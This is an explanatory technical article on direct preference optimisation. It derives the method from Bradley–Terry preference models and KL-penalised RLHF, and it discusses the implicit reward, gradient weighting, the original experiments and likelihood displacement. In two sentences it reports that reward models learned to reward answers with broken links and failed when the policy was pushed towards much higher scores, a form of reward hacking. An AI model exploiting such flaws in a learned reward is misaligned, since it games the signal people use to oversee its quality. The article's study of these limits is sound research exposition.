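# Direct preference optimisation as an implicit reward model: what it inherits from pairwise preference losses

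## Learning a reward from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where somebody has marked one answer in each pair as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers roughly as people would, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO drops the separate network but still uses a reward model's loss, applying it to the language model itself. It therefore inherits that loss's assumptions about people's preferences.

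Both methods start from a language model that can already answer questions. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a network that continues text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on prompts paired with good answers, turns it into one that replies. These steps leave out qualities that are hard to demonstrate or check, such as how good a short poem is. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves.

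### Why annotators compare instead of scoring

Annotators can either give each answer a score, such as a mark out of ten, or compare answers with each other. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried absolute scores early on and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, while comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had reached much the same view in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

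The best direct measurement comes from outside language modelling. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave crowdworkers seven tasks, with 100 workers per task. Some workers had to supply numbers, and others only had to pick the item with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. Workers who compared made fewer mistakes and finished faster on all seven tasks. When the task was to judge distances between cities, comparing had an error rate of 17% and took a median of 84 seconds, while scoring had an error rate of 46% and took 305 seconds. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one and then comparing the scores, as the researchers did, because scoring could then hardly have come out worse.

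The gain was smallest for advertising taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot, where the figures were 29% and 31%. "Error" here meant disagreement between workers, because a tagline has no true score. Each comparison also yields only one bit of information, while a mark from 0 to 100 can carry far more. Comparing is therefore better only when the comparisons have little enough noise to make up for the lost information.

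### What a preference dataset contains

Each record is a triple (x, y_w, y_l): a prompt x, the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l, with w for "winner" and l for "loser". In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. The chosen answer is a sentence without capitals, and the rejected one is nearly the same sentence with a capital at the start. A few lines of code can label that pair, but most pairs need a judge. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of the same course that the judge in current DPO datasets is usually a strong language model.

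Preference data usually records less than the annotator expressed. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The resulting data contains no ties and doesn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

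### From rewards to probabilities

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a number r(x, y), the reward. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where ≻ means "preferred to" and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp r(x, y₁) gives the right-hand form. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter: rewards of 1 and 0 give 73%, and so do rewards of 101 and 100.

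Inverting the formula gives the reward difference between two answers as the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1−p)), so an 88% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2. Chess ratings use the same relation on a different scale, where one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which people's choices would follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Every answer has a single true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two rewards and picks the answer with the larger total, so the only randomness is in which annotator receives the pair. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula; a normal distribution gives the closely related Thurstone model. Sun and colleagues add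 that one can also derive Bradley–Terry by assuming that each annotator's choice is itself random. A probability of 70% may therefore mean that 70% of people always prefer the first answer, or that everyone prefers it 70% of the time, and the formula is the same in both cases.

The logistic curve does fit some real data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from Anthropic, plots how often reward models picked the answer that people preferred, against the gap between the two answers' scores. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons tracked the curve closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. Because this check averages over pairs much like the training pairs, it doesn't establish whether the probability for any single pair is right. The paper also reports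 serious failures once training pushed the language model towards much higher scores.

### The pairwise logistic loss

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them by maximum likelihood: they look for the reward function under which the recorded labels were most probable. If the labels are independent given the rewards, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The average over the dataset D is the pairwise logistic loss:

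L(r) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D} [log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

If d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). The slope is negative, so gradient descent increases d, and its size is the probability that the current rewards give to the opposite label.

| d | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Push to increase d |
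|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Developers usually build an explicit reward model by replacing the SFT model's final layer, which computes next-token probabilities, with a linear layer that has a single output. The resulting network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For each pair, it scores both answers, and gradient descent on the loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

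*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, describes a full-scale version. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its training set covered 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

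More commonly, each answer appears in only one comparison, so a reward dataset with N answers typically has N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to rate each model from its own results. A single label records which of two answers won but gives almost no information about the margin, so the size of a learned reward difference comes from how the network generalises across similar answers.

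### Training the language model against the reward

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the policy is the language model. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model.

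A measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy piles probability onto answers that the reference makes rare. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises, on average over prompts,

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

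The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. The last two columns show the value of the objective.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
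|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The best policy gives the worse answer about a quarter of the time at β = 1 and almost never at β = 0.1.

Without the penalty, the policy would drift to whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the annotators saw. Ziegler and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves some variety in the answers and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

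Language models generate text by picking discrete tokens, so gradients can't flow from the reward back through a sampled answer. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They sample answers, score them, subtract the penalty, and raise the probability of the answers that scored well. DPO starts from an exact formula for the best policy.

### Disagreement and error

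A label can favour the answer with the lower reward because people disagree or because someone made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model accounts only for disagreement.

Disagreement between annotators is normal. When Ziegler and colleagues each chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When two answers are about equally good, a reward difference near 0 gives each a probability near 50% of being preferred, and opposite labels on the same pair can both be correct. If eight out of ten annotators prefer answer A, the loss over those ten labels is lowest when the reward difference d satisfies σ(d) = 0.8, so d = log 4, or about 1.39. The two dissenting labels do no harm and keep the difference from being larger.

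People sometimes misread or misclick even when one answer is far better. Under Bradley–Terry, however, the chance of a contrary label shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward, d, grows, and at a difference of 10 it is about 1 in 22,000. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to 0.9·σ(d) + 0.05, so no preference can exceed 95%. The change matters most when a label is flipped, meaning that it favours the worse answer. At a true difference of 10, a flipped label gives a loss of 10 under the plain formula, and training pulls the difference down with nearly the maximum force. With the 10% allowance, the loss is about 3 and the pull almost vanishes.

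Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) replaces their figure with a constant fitted to the data. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives its simulated annotators separate settings for how closely their choices follow the reward gap and for the fixed probability that a finished label is flipped. The standard preference loss for language models, which DPO adopted, has no term for flipped labels.

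Real labels do not come sorted in this way. An 80–20 split fits a difference of 1.39 with no mistakes and a difference of 1.61 with the 10% allowance equally well. With only one label per pair, there is no split to observe. A mistake that annotators share looks like a genuine preference under either formula. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, and a reward model that fits such labels will reward broken links.

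### DPO in 2026

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, still includes DPO in its standard sequence: SFT, then preference tuning by RLHF or a descendant that needs less compute, such as DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Lambert counts Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the recent open models trained with DPO, and thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one. DPO may be a poor fit for instructions that a program can verify. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO made answers about one and a half times as long without improving compliance, which led to a switch to reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

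## How DPO makes the policy its own reward model

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by solving the second stage of RLHF algebraically. The solution is a formula for the best policy under any given reward. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which a given policy is best. Training can then adjust the policy to fit that reward to the labels, using the pairwise logistic loss.

### The best policy for a known reward

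Take one prompt x, a reward r and a β above zero. Among all possible distributions over answers, the one with the highest expected reward minus KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), which is larger for answers with a higher reward r. Dividing by Z(x), the partition function, makes the results add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work on reinforcement learning, the oldest of it from 2007.

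Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and β = 1. The reference policy favours A, but C has the highest reward.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward r | exp(r/β) | π_ref · exp(r/β) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | Z = 2.793 | 1.000 |

The proof that no other policy does better is short. The KL divergence is an average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π, so the whole objective is the average of r − β·log(π/π_ref). Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

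β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL term changes with the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest at π = π*, where it equals β·log Z(x), which is 1.027 in the example. The reference policy scores 0.700, and always answering C scores 0.391 because the KL penalty of 1.609 cancels most of the reward of 2.

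Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence and π* is the posterior. Before the update, the odds of C against A are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. The evidence multiplies them by e², about 7.4, giving new odds of about 2.96, which is 0.529 divided by 0.179. On this reading, the KL penalty makes the target a sensible distribution over texts, so it is more than a safety device added to reinforcement learning.

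### Reading the reward off the policy

The equation that appeared in the proof is the one DPO needs:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The first term in the expression for the reward is the implicit reward, which compares the answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference. It is positive for answers that are more probable under the policy and negative for those that are less probable. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer.

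In the example, the implicit rewards are −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. The original rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so each has dropped by log Z = 1.027, and the gaps between neighbouring answers are still 1. Changing β changes the policy a great deal but leaves these gaps the same.

| β | π* for A, B, C | β·log Z | Implicit rewards for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ≈0, 0.00007, 0.99993 | 1.839 | −1.839, −0.839, 0.161 |
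| 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.027 | −1.027, −0.027, 0.973 |
| 10 | 0.465, 0.308, 0.227 | 0.731 | −0.731, 0.269, 1.269 |

With β = 10, the penalty is so strong that the best policy has barely moved from the reference policy, and it still gives A most often although A has the lowest reward. But its implicit reward ranks C first, because C's probability has risen and A's has fallen. An answer's probability alone is therefore a poor guide to its implicit reward.

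### A sum over every possible answer

Recovering r itself requires Z(x), which is a sum over every answer the model could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of just 100 tokens, so the sum has too many terms to compute.

Estimating Z(x) by sampling is impractical when β is small. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers drawn from the reference policy, so one could estimate it by scoring a sample of those answers and taking the mean of exp(r/β). In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about 10^40 samples. Because of the exponential, almost all of the average comes from answers whose reward is around ten standard deviations above the mean, and sampling practically never finds one.

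Some kinds of reward avoid the problem. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. If the original rewards vary continuously, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and Z is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1). Their method can then train on single scored answers instead of pairs. On a set of programming problems, it passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO, but it requires generating and scoring a batch of reference answers for each prompt beforehand. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Z(x) is 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1), where p is the share of reference answers that are correct, so only p has to be estimated. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates β·log Z(x) for such rewards by averaging over reference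 answers.

This shortcut isn't available with preference data, because nobody has scored the answers. DPO can do without Z(x) because comparing two answers doesn't require it.

### From the cancellation to the loss

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β·log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

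P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β·log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

The implicit rewards of C and A differ by 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2, and the original rewards differ by 2 − 0 = 2, so 88% of labels should favour C under either set of rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) also cancels for full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. *GIFT* (Wang, 2025) removes Z(x) from a group of answers to one prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Z(x) drops out in both cases because all the answers being compared share a prompt.

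The right-hand side now contains two language models and no reward model. The reference policy is available. The optimal policy π* is what training should find, so DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and chooses its weights by maximum likelihood, exactly as developers do for an explicit reward model. If m is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one,

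m = β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

then the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D} [log σ(m)].

The DPO loss is the pairwise logistic loss from the previous section, with the implicit reward replacing the reward model's output. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every implicit reward and every margin is initially zero.

Computing the loss for each pair takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of both answers under the policy and under the reference. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* implements the loss in four lines of code. Because the reference never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. The policy doesn't need to generate any text during training.

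The DPO formula doesn't specify where the preference pairs come from. In the original recipe, the reference policy generates both answers and people label them, but developers often reuse someone else's dataset. When the model that generated the answers isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference, so that the answers are at least typical of it. Recent recipes vary the source of the pairs more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a round of DPO on a fixed dataset, then a round of "online" DPO, which keeps a dataset's prompts but discards its stored answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate preference dataset for each of its two model sizes.

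*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the answers brought no improvement over the previous generation's data, but that pairs with a larger contrast between the chosen and rejected answers did help. This is plausible because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so improving both equally needn't make the label more informative.

### Which rewards a policy can express

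Rafailov and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that a policy can represent any preferences that an explicit reward model can. This holds even though the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, while an explicit reward model can output any number for any answer.

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because f(x) cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies both the numerator of the optimal policy formula and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β). If the rewards in the example were 100, 101 and 102, Z(x) would be e^100 times larger and the optimal policy would still be (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

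By Theorem 1, every such class of equivalent rewards has a member of the form β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β·log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives this member. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the inversion formula it equals β·log(π*/π_ref).

There is only one such member. Suppose there were two, with policies π and π′. Their rewards would differ by some f(x), so π′(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp(f(x)/β) for every answer. Summing over all answers gives 1 on the left and exp(f(x)/β) on the right, so f(x) must be 0.

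This member is the one whose partition function equals 1. In the example, 0.5·e^(−1.027) + 0.3·e^(−0.027) + 0.2·e^(0.973) = 1. Every policy, trained or not, is therefore exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so once DPO has fitted the reward to the labels, the second stage of RLHF is unnecessary.

The amount subtracted can differ a lot between prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example where the prompt is an engine's mileage, low or high, and the answer is to keep or replace the engine. With β = 0.5, Z is 4.58 at low mileage and 0.82 at high mileage, so the implicit rewards are 0.76 below the true ones at low mileage and 0.10 above them at high mileage. At each mileage, the gap in implicit reward between keeping and replacing the engine is still correct.

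Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO involves no "loss of generality". This requires the reference policy to give every answer a probability above zero. If π_ref(C) were 0, the optimal policy would never answer C however good it was, and no policy could express C's reward. Language models meet this condition in principle, since their output layer gives every token at least a tiny probability. β must also be above zero. Without a penalty, the optimal policy would always give the best answer, whether it led by 0.1 or by 10. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for unfinished answers, one token at a time, under the same two conditions.

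A harder condition to meet is that the policy can be any distribution. The derivation assumes what Rafailov and colleagues' appendix calls a "general non-parametric policy class", in which each prompt's probabilities can change independently of the others. A real network has a finite number of weights, and changing them for one prompt changes its answers to others. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise relies on a one-to-one match between rewards and policies only when the policy is unconstrained. When the policy class doesn't contain the policy that matches the reward, DPO finds the closest fit within the class. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), the measure of closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and the result can differ from that of two-stage RLHF.

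The theorem is also about which rewards a policy can express, and a policy that can express the right reward may still fail to learn it from a limited set of labels.

### What each update does

The slope of the pairwise logistic loss, −(1 − σ(m)), can also be written as −σ(−m). The reference policy is frozen, so only the two terms containing π change with the network's weights θ. The chain rule gives

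∇_θ L_DPO = −β · E[σ(−m) · (∇_θ log π(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π(y_l|x))].

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, which cancels the minus sign. The bracket therefore gives the direction of the update, towards weights that make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor σ(−m) determines how much each pair contributes to the update, and β scales every contribution.

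DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), the same weight used to train an explicit reward model, with the margin m in place of the reward difference d. The pairs with the most weight are therefore those where the implicit reward disagrees most strongly with the label, whether the implicit reward or the label is wrong.

As with an explicit reward model, labels that disagree with the majority stop the margin from growing too large. Suppose 88% of labels favour C and 12% favour A. When C's margin over A is 2, each label for C has a weight of 0.12 and each label for A has a weight of 0.88, so their total effects cancel.

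The loss depends only on the margin, so the chosen answer doesn't have to become more probable. Lambert points out that the loss also falls when both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses it faster. In the example, people prefer B to A 73% of the time, yet the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.292, slightly below its reference probability of 0.3, because both A and B lose probability to C. B's drop is correct here, but nothing in the loss for a single pair requires the lost probability to go to a good answer.

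β affects the weighting as well as the overall size of the updates. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proves this for a related loss that divides log-probabilities by answer length, and the reasoning carries over to DPO because β also sits inside σ(−m). The table shows the weight for different values of m/β, which is the chosen answer's log-ratio log(π/π_ref) minus the rejected answer's.

| m/β | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 1 |
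|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.000000002 |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, and *Apertus 1.5* uses the same value for its online round. At this value, the policy has to change a good deal before the pairs' weights differ noticeably. With β = 1, a pair has little effect on training almost as soon as the policy has learned it.

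### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which lacks the weight. It raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) with constant strength, with an optional coefficient to weaken the lowering. They included it in their simplest experiment, on film reviews, but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue experiments because it produced mostly meaningless answers there. In one of the two samples they print, the summary of a forum post about a relationship begins with "girl" and then repeats "when" dozens of times.

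They take this as a sign that the weighting matters, and attribute the collapse to lowering probabilities without limit. The second explanation is more convincing. In the DPO gradient, π_ref appears only inside the weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference policy and everything that kept the new policy near it. In the three-answer example, a constant weight would produce a net push of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 towards C over A, however far apart the two already were, and A's probability would shrink towards zero for as long as training continued. The experiment shows that something must stop the push, but not that σ(−m) is the best way to do so or that the benefit comes from concentrating on wrongly ranked pairs.

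SLiC-HF, a slightly older method, stops the push differently. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives its loss, which pushes with constant force until the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed amount δ, then stops. An extra term keeps the probability of a known good answer high. The loss has no reference policy, so it doesn't define an implicit reward like DPO's. Lambert regards SLiC-HF as the first modern method of this family and says it never caught on, for reasons that are hard to untangle.

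### The 2023 experiments

The original paper compared DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the cleanest test, a version of GPT-2 had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could plot the reward each method gained against its KL divergence from the reference. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods aim at the same objective, so this result points to PPO's difficulty in reaching the optimum and isn't evidence that DPO learned a better reward. Part of the difficulty may come from the partition function. PPO's updates are noisy unless a baseline is subtracted from the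 reward. The ideal baseline is β·log Z(x), which developers have to approximate for PPO but which is already subtracted in DPO's implicit reward.

On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared each method's output with summaries written by people. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47% of the time with one wording of the instructions and 54% with another, so a four-point gap between GPT-4 win rates is weak evidence that DPO is better. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

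For dialogue, the researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the chosen answers in the dataset. The researchers had no proper comparison with PPO, because the public PPO model they tried did no better than an untuned one. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, as scored by a reward model, and DPO did about as well or better.

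Other developers took a few months to repeat the success. Lambert recalls that they didn't find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates, until about the autumn of 2023. Zephyr-β, released that October, was the first popular model to use DPO. Nvidia later used DPO or a close variant for Nemotron-4 340B, which is more than fifty times the size of the largest model in the original experiments.

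## What a reward learned from differences leaves open

The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so many different rewards fit the same labels equally well. Most of this freedom is harmless in a separate reward model, because its scores have no effect until somebody uses them. DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so some changes to it affect what the model writes without affecting the loss.

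### Rewards for different prompts

As the previous section showed, the labels can't distinguish rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt. Statisticians represent this problem with a comparison graph, which has a point for every item and a line between any two items that somebody compared. According to *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025), determining the scores requires one extra condition for each connected part of the graph, such as setting one item's score to zero. In preference data, nobody compares answers to different prompts, so no line connects one prompt's answers to another's, and each prompt has its own unknown reward level.

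In an explicit reward model, the level of the rewards for each prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work on RLHF removed this level by shifting the rewards to average zero for every prompt. The implicit reward doesn't need this step, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the level.

The fixed level doesn't measure quality, though. If all the possible answers to a prompt are equally good, or all equally bad, the best policy is the reference policy and every implicit reward is zero. So a developer can't use implicit rewards to find the prompts that a model handles badly, or to throw out every answer below some quality threshold across a dataset. Explicit rewards have the same limitation when the training data contains only pairs. The limitation doesn't affect the policy, since equivalent rewards share a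 best policy.

### The unit of reward

A reward difference is the log-odds that people prefer one answer to another, so it measures how consistently they choose that answer and only indirectly how much better it is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger difference than an important one that half the annotators miss.

The unit matters because the policy turns reward differences into probabilities. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the optimal policy's odds of producing the chosen answer rather than the rejected one. They equal the reference policy's odds times (p/(1−p))^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer.

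| Labels favouring the better answer | Reward difference | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | × 1.5 | × 58 |
| 75% | 1.10 | × 3 | × 59,000 |
| 90% | 2.20 | × 9 | × 3.5 billion |

At the usual β of 0.1, a 60–40 preference is enough to turn even odds between two responses under the reference model into 58 to 1 under the trained policy. Careless labelling weakens this effect. If a fifth of annotators answer at random, a 90% preference shows up as 82%, and the reward difference shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. For that pair, this changes the policy as much as raising β by 45% would.

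An explicit reward model learns its differences in the same unit. Sun and colleagues argue that this need not matter because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Order is enough when a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences. Stretching the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10 preserves their order, but in the previous section's three-answer example with β = 1 it raises C's probability under the optimal policy from 0.53 to 0.9997. Two-stage RLHF has a practical advantage here because developers can look at the spread of the rewards before they choose β, whereas in DPO they must choose it before there are any rewards to look at.

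### When both answers become less likely

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both start with a probability of 0.2, and training lowers the chosen answer to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.01. Their log-ratios are then log 0.5 and log 0.05, so m/β has risen from 0 to log 10, or 2.30. The loss has fallen, yet the model now gives the chosen answer half as often. The loss would be the same for any other pair of probabilities in a 10 to 1 ratio, including pairs in which the chosen answer had become more likely.

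| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | m/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Both fall | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.890 | 2.30 |
| Both nearly vanish | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9989 | 2.30 |
| Their sum stays the same | 0.364 | 0.036 | 0.600 | 2.30 |
| Their product stays the same | 0.632 | 0.063 | 0.304 | 2.30 |

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, describe this as one equation with two unknowns. The loss fixes only the ratio between the two probabilities, so any pair with that ratio satisfies the equation.

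An explicit reward model can also lower both scores together, but scores aren't probabilities, so this alone makes neither answer less likely. The second stage of RLHF then sets the probabilities, with a penalty that applies to every answer the policy might give.

In practice, the chosen answer often becomes less likely during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

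Earlier researchers had attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by having a model agree or disagree with statements in a single token, and training on one prompt at a time with one preferred and one rejected token. The preferred token's probability still fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point. The table gives four of their cases, each averaged over ten runs.

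| Model | Preferred over | Preferred token's probability | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

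The displacement was mostly harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings. When they had similar meanings, the probability often went to a token that meant the opposite of both.

### Where the lost probability goes

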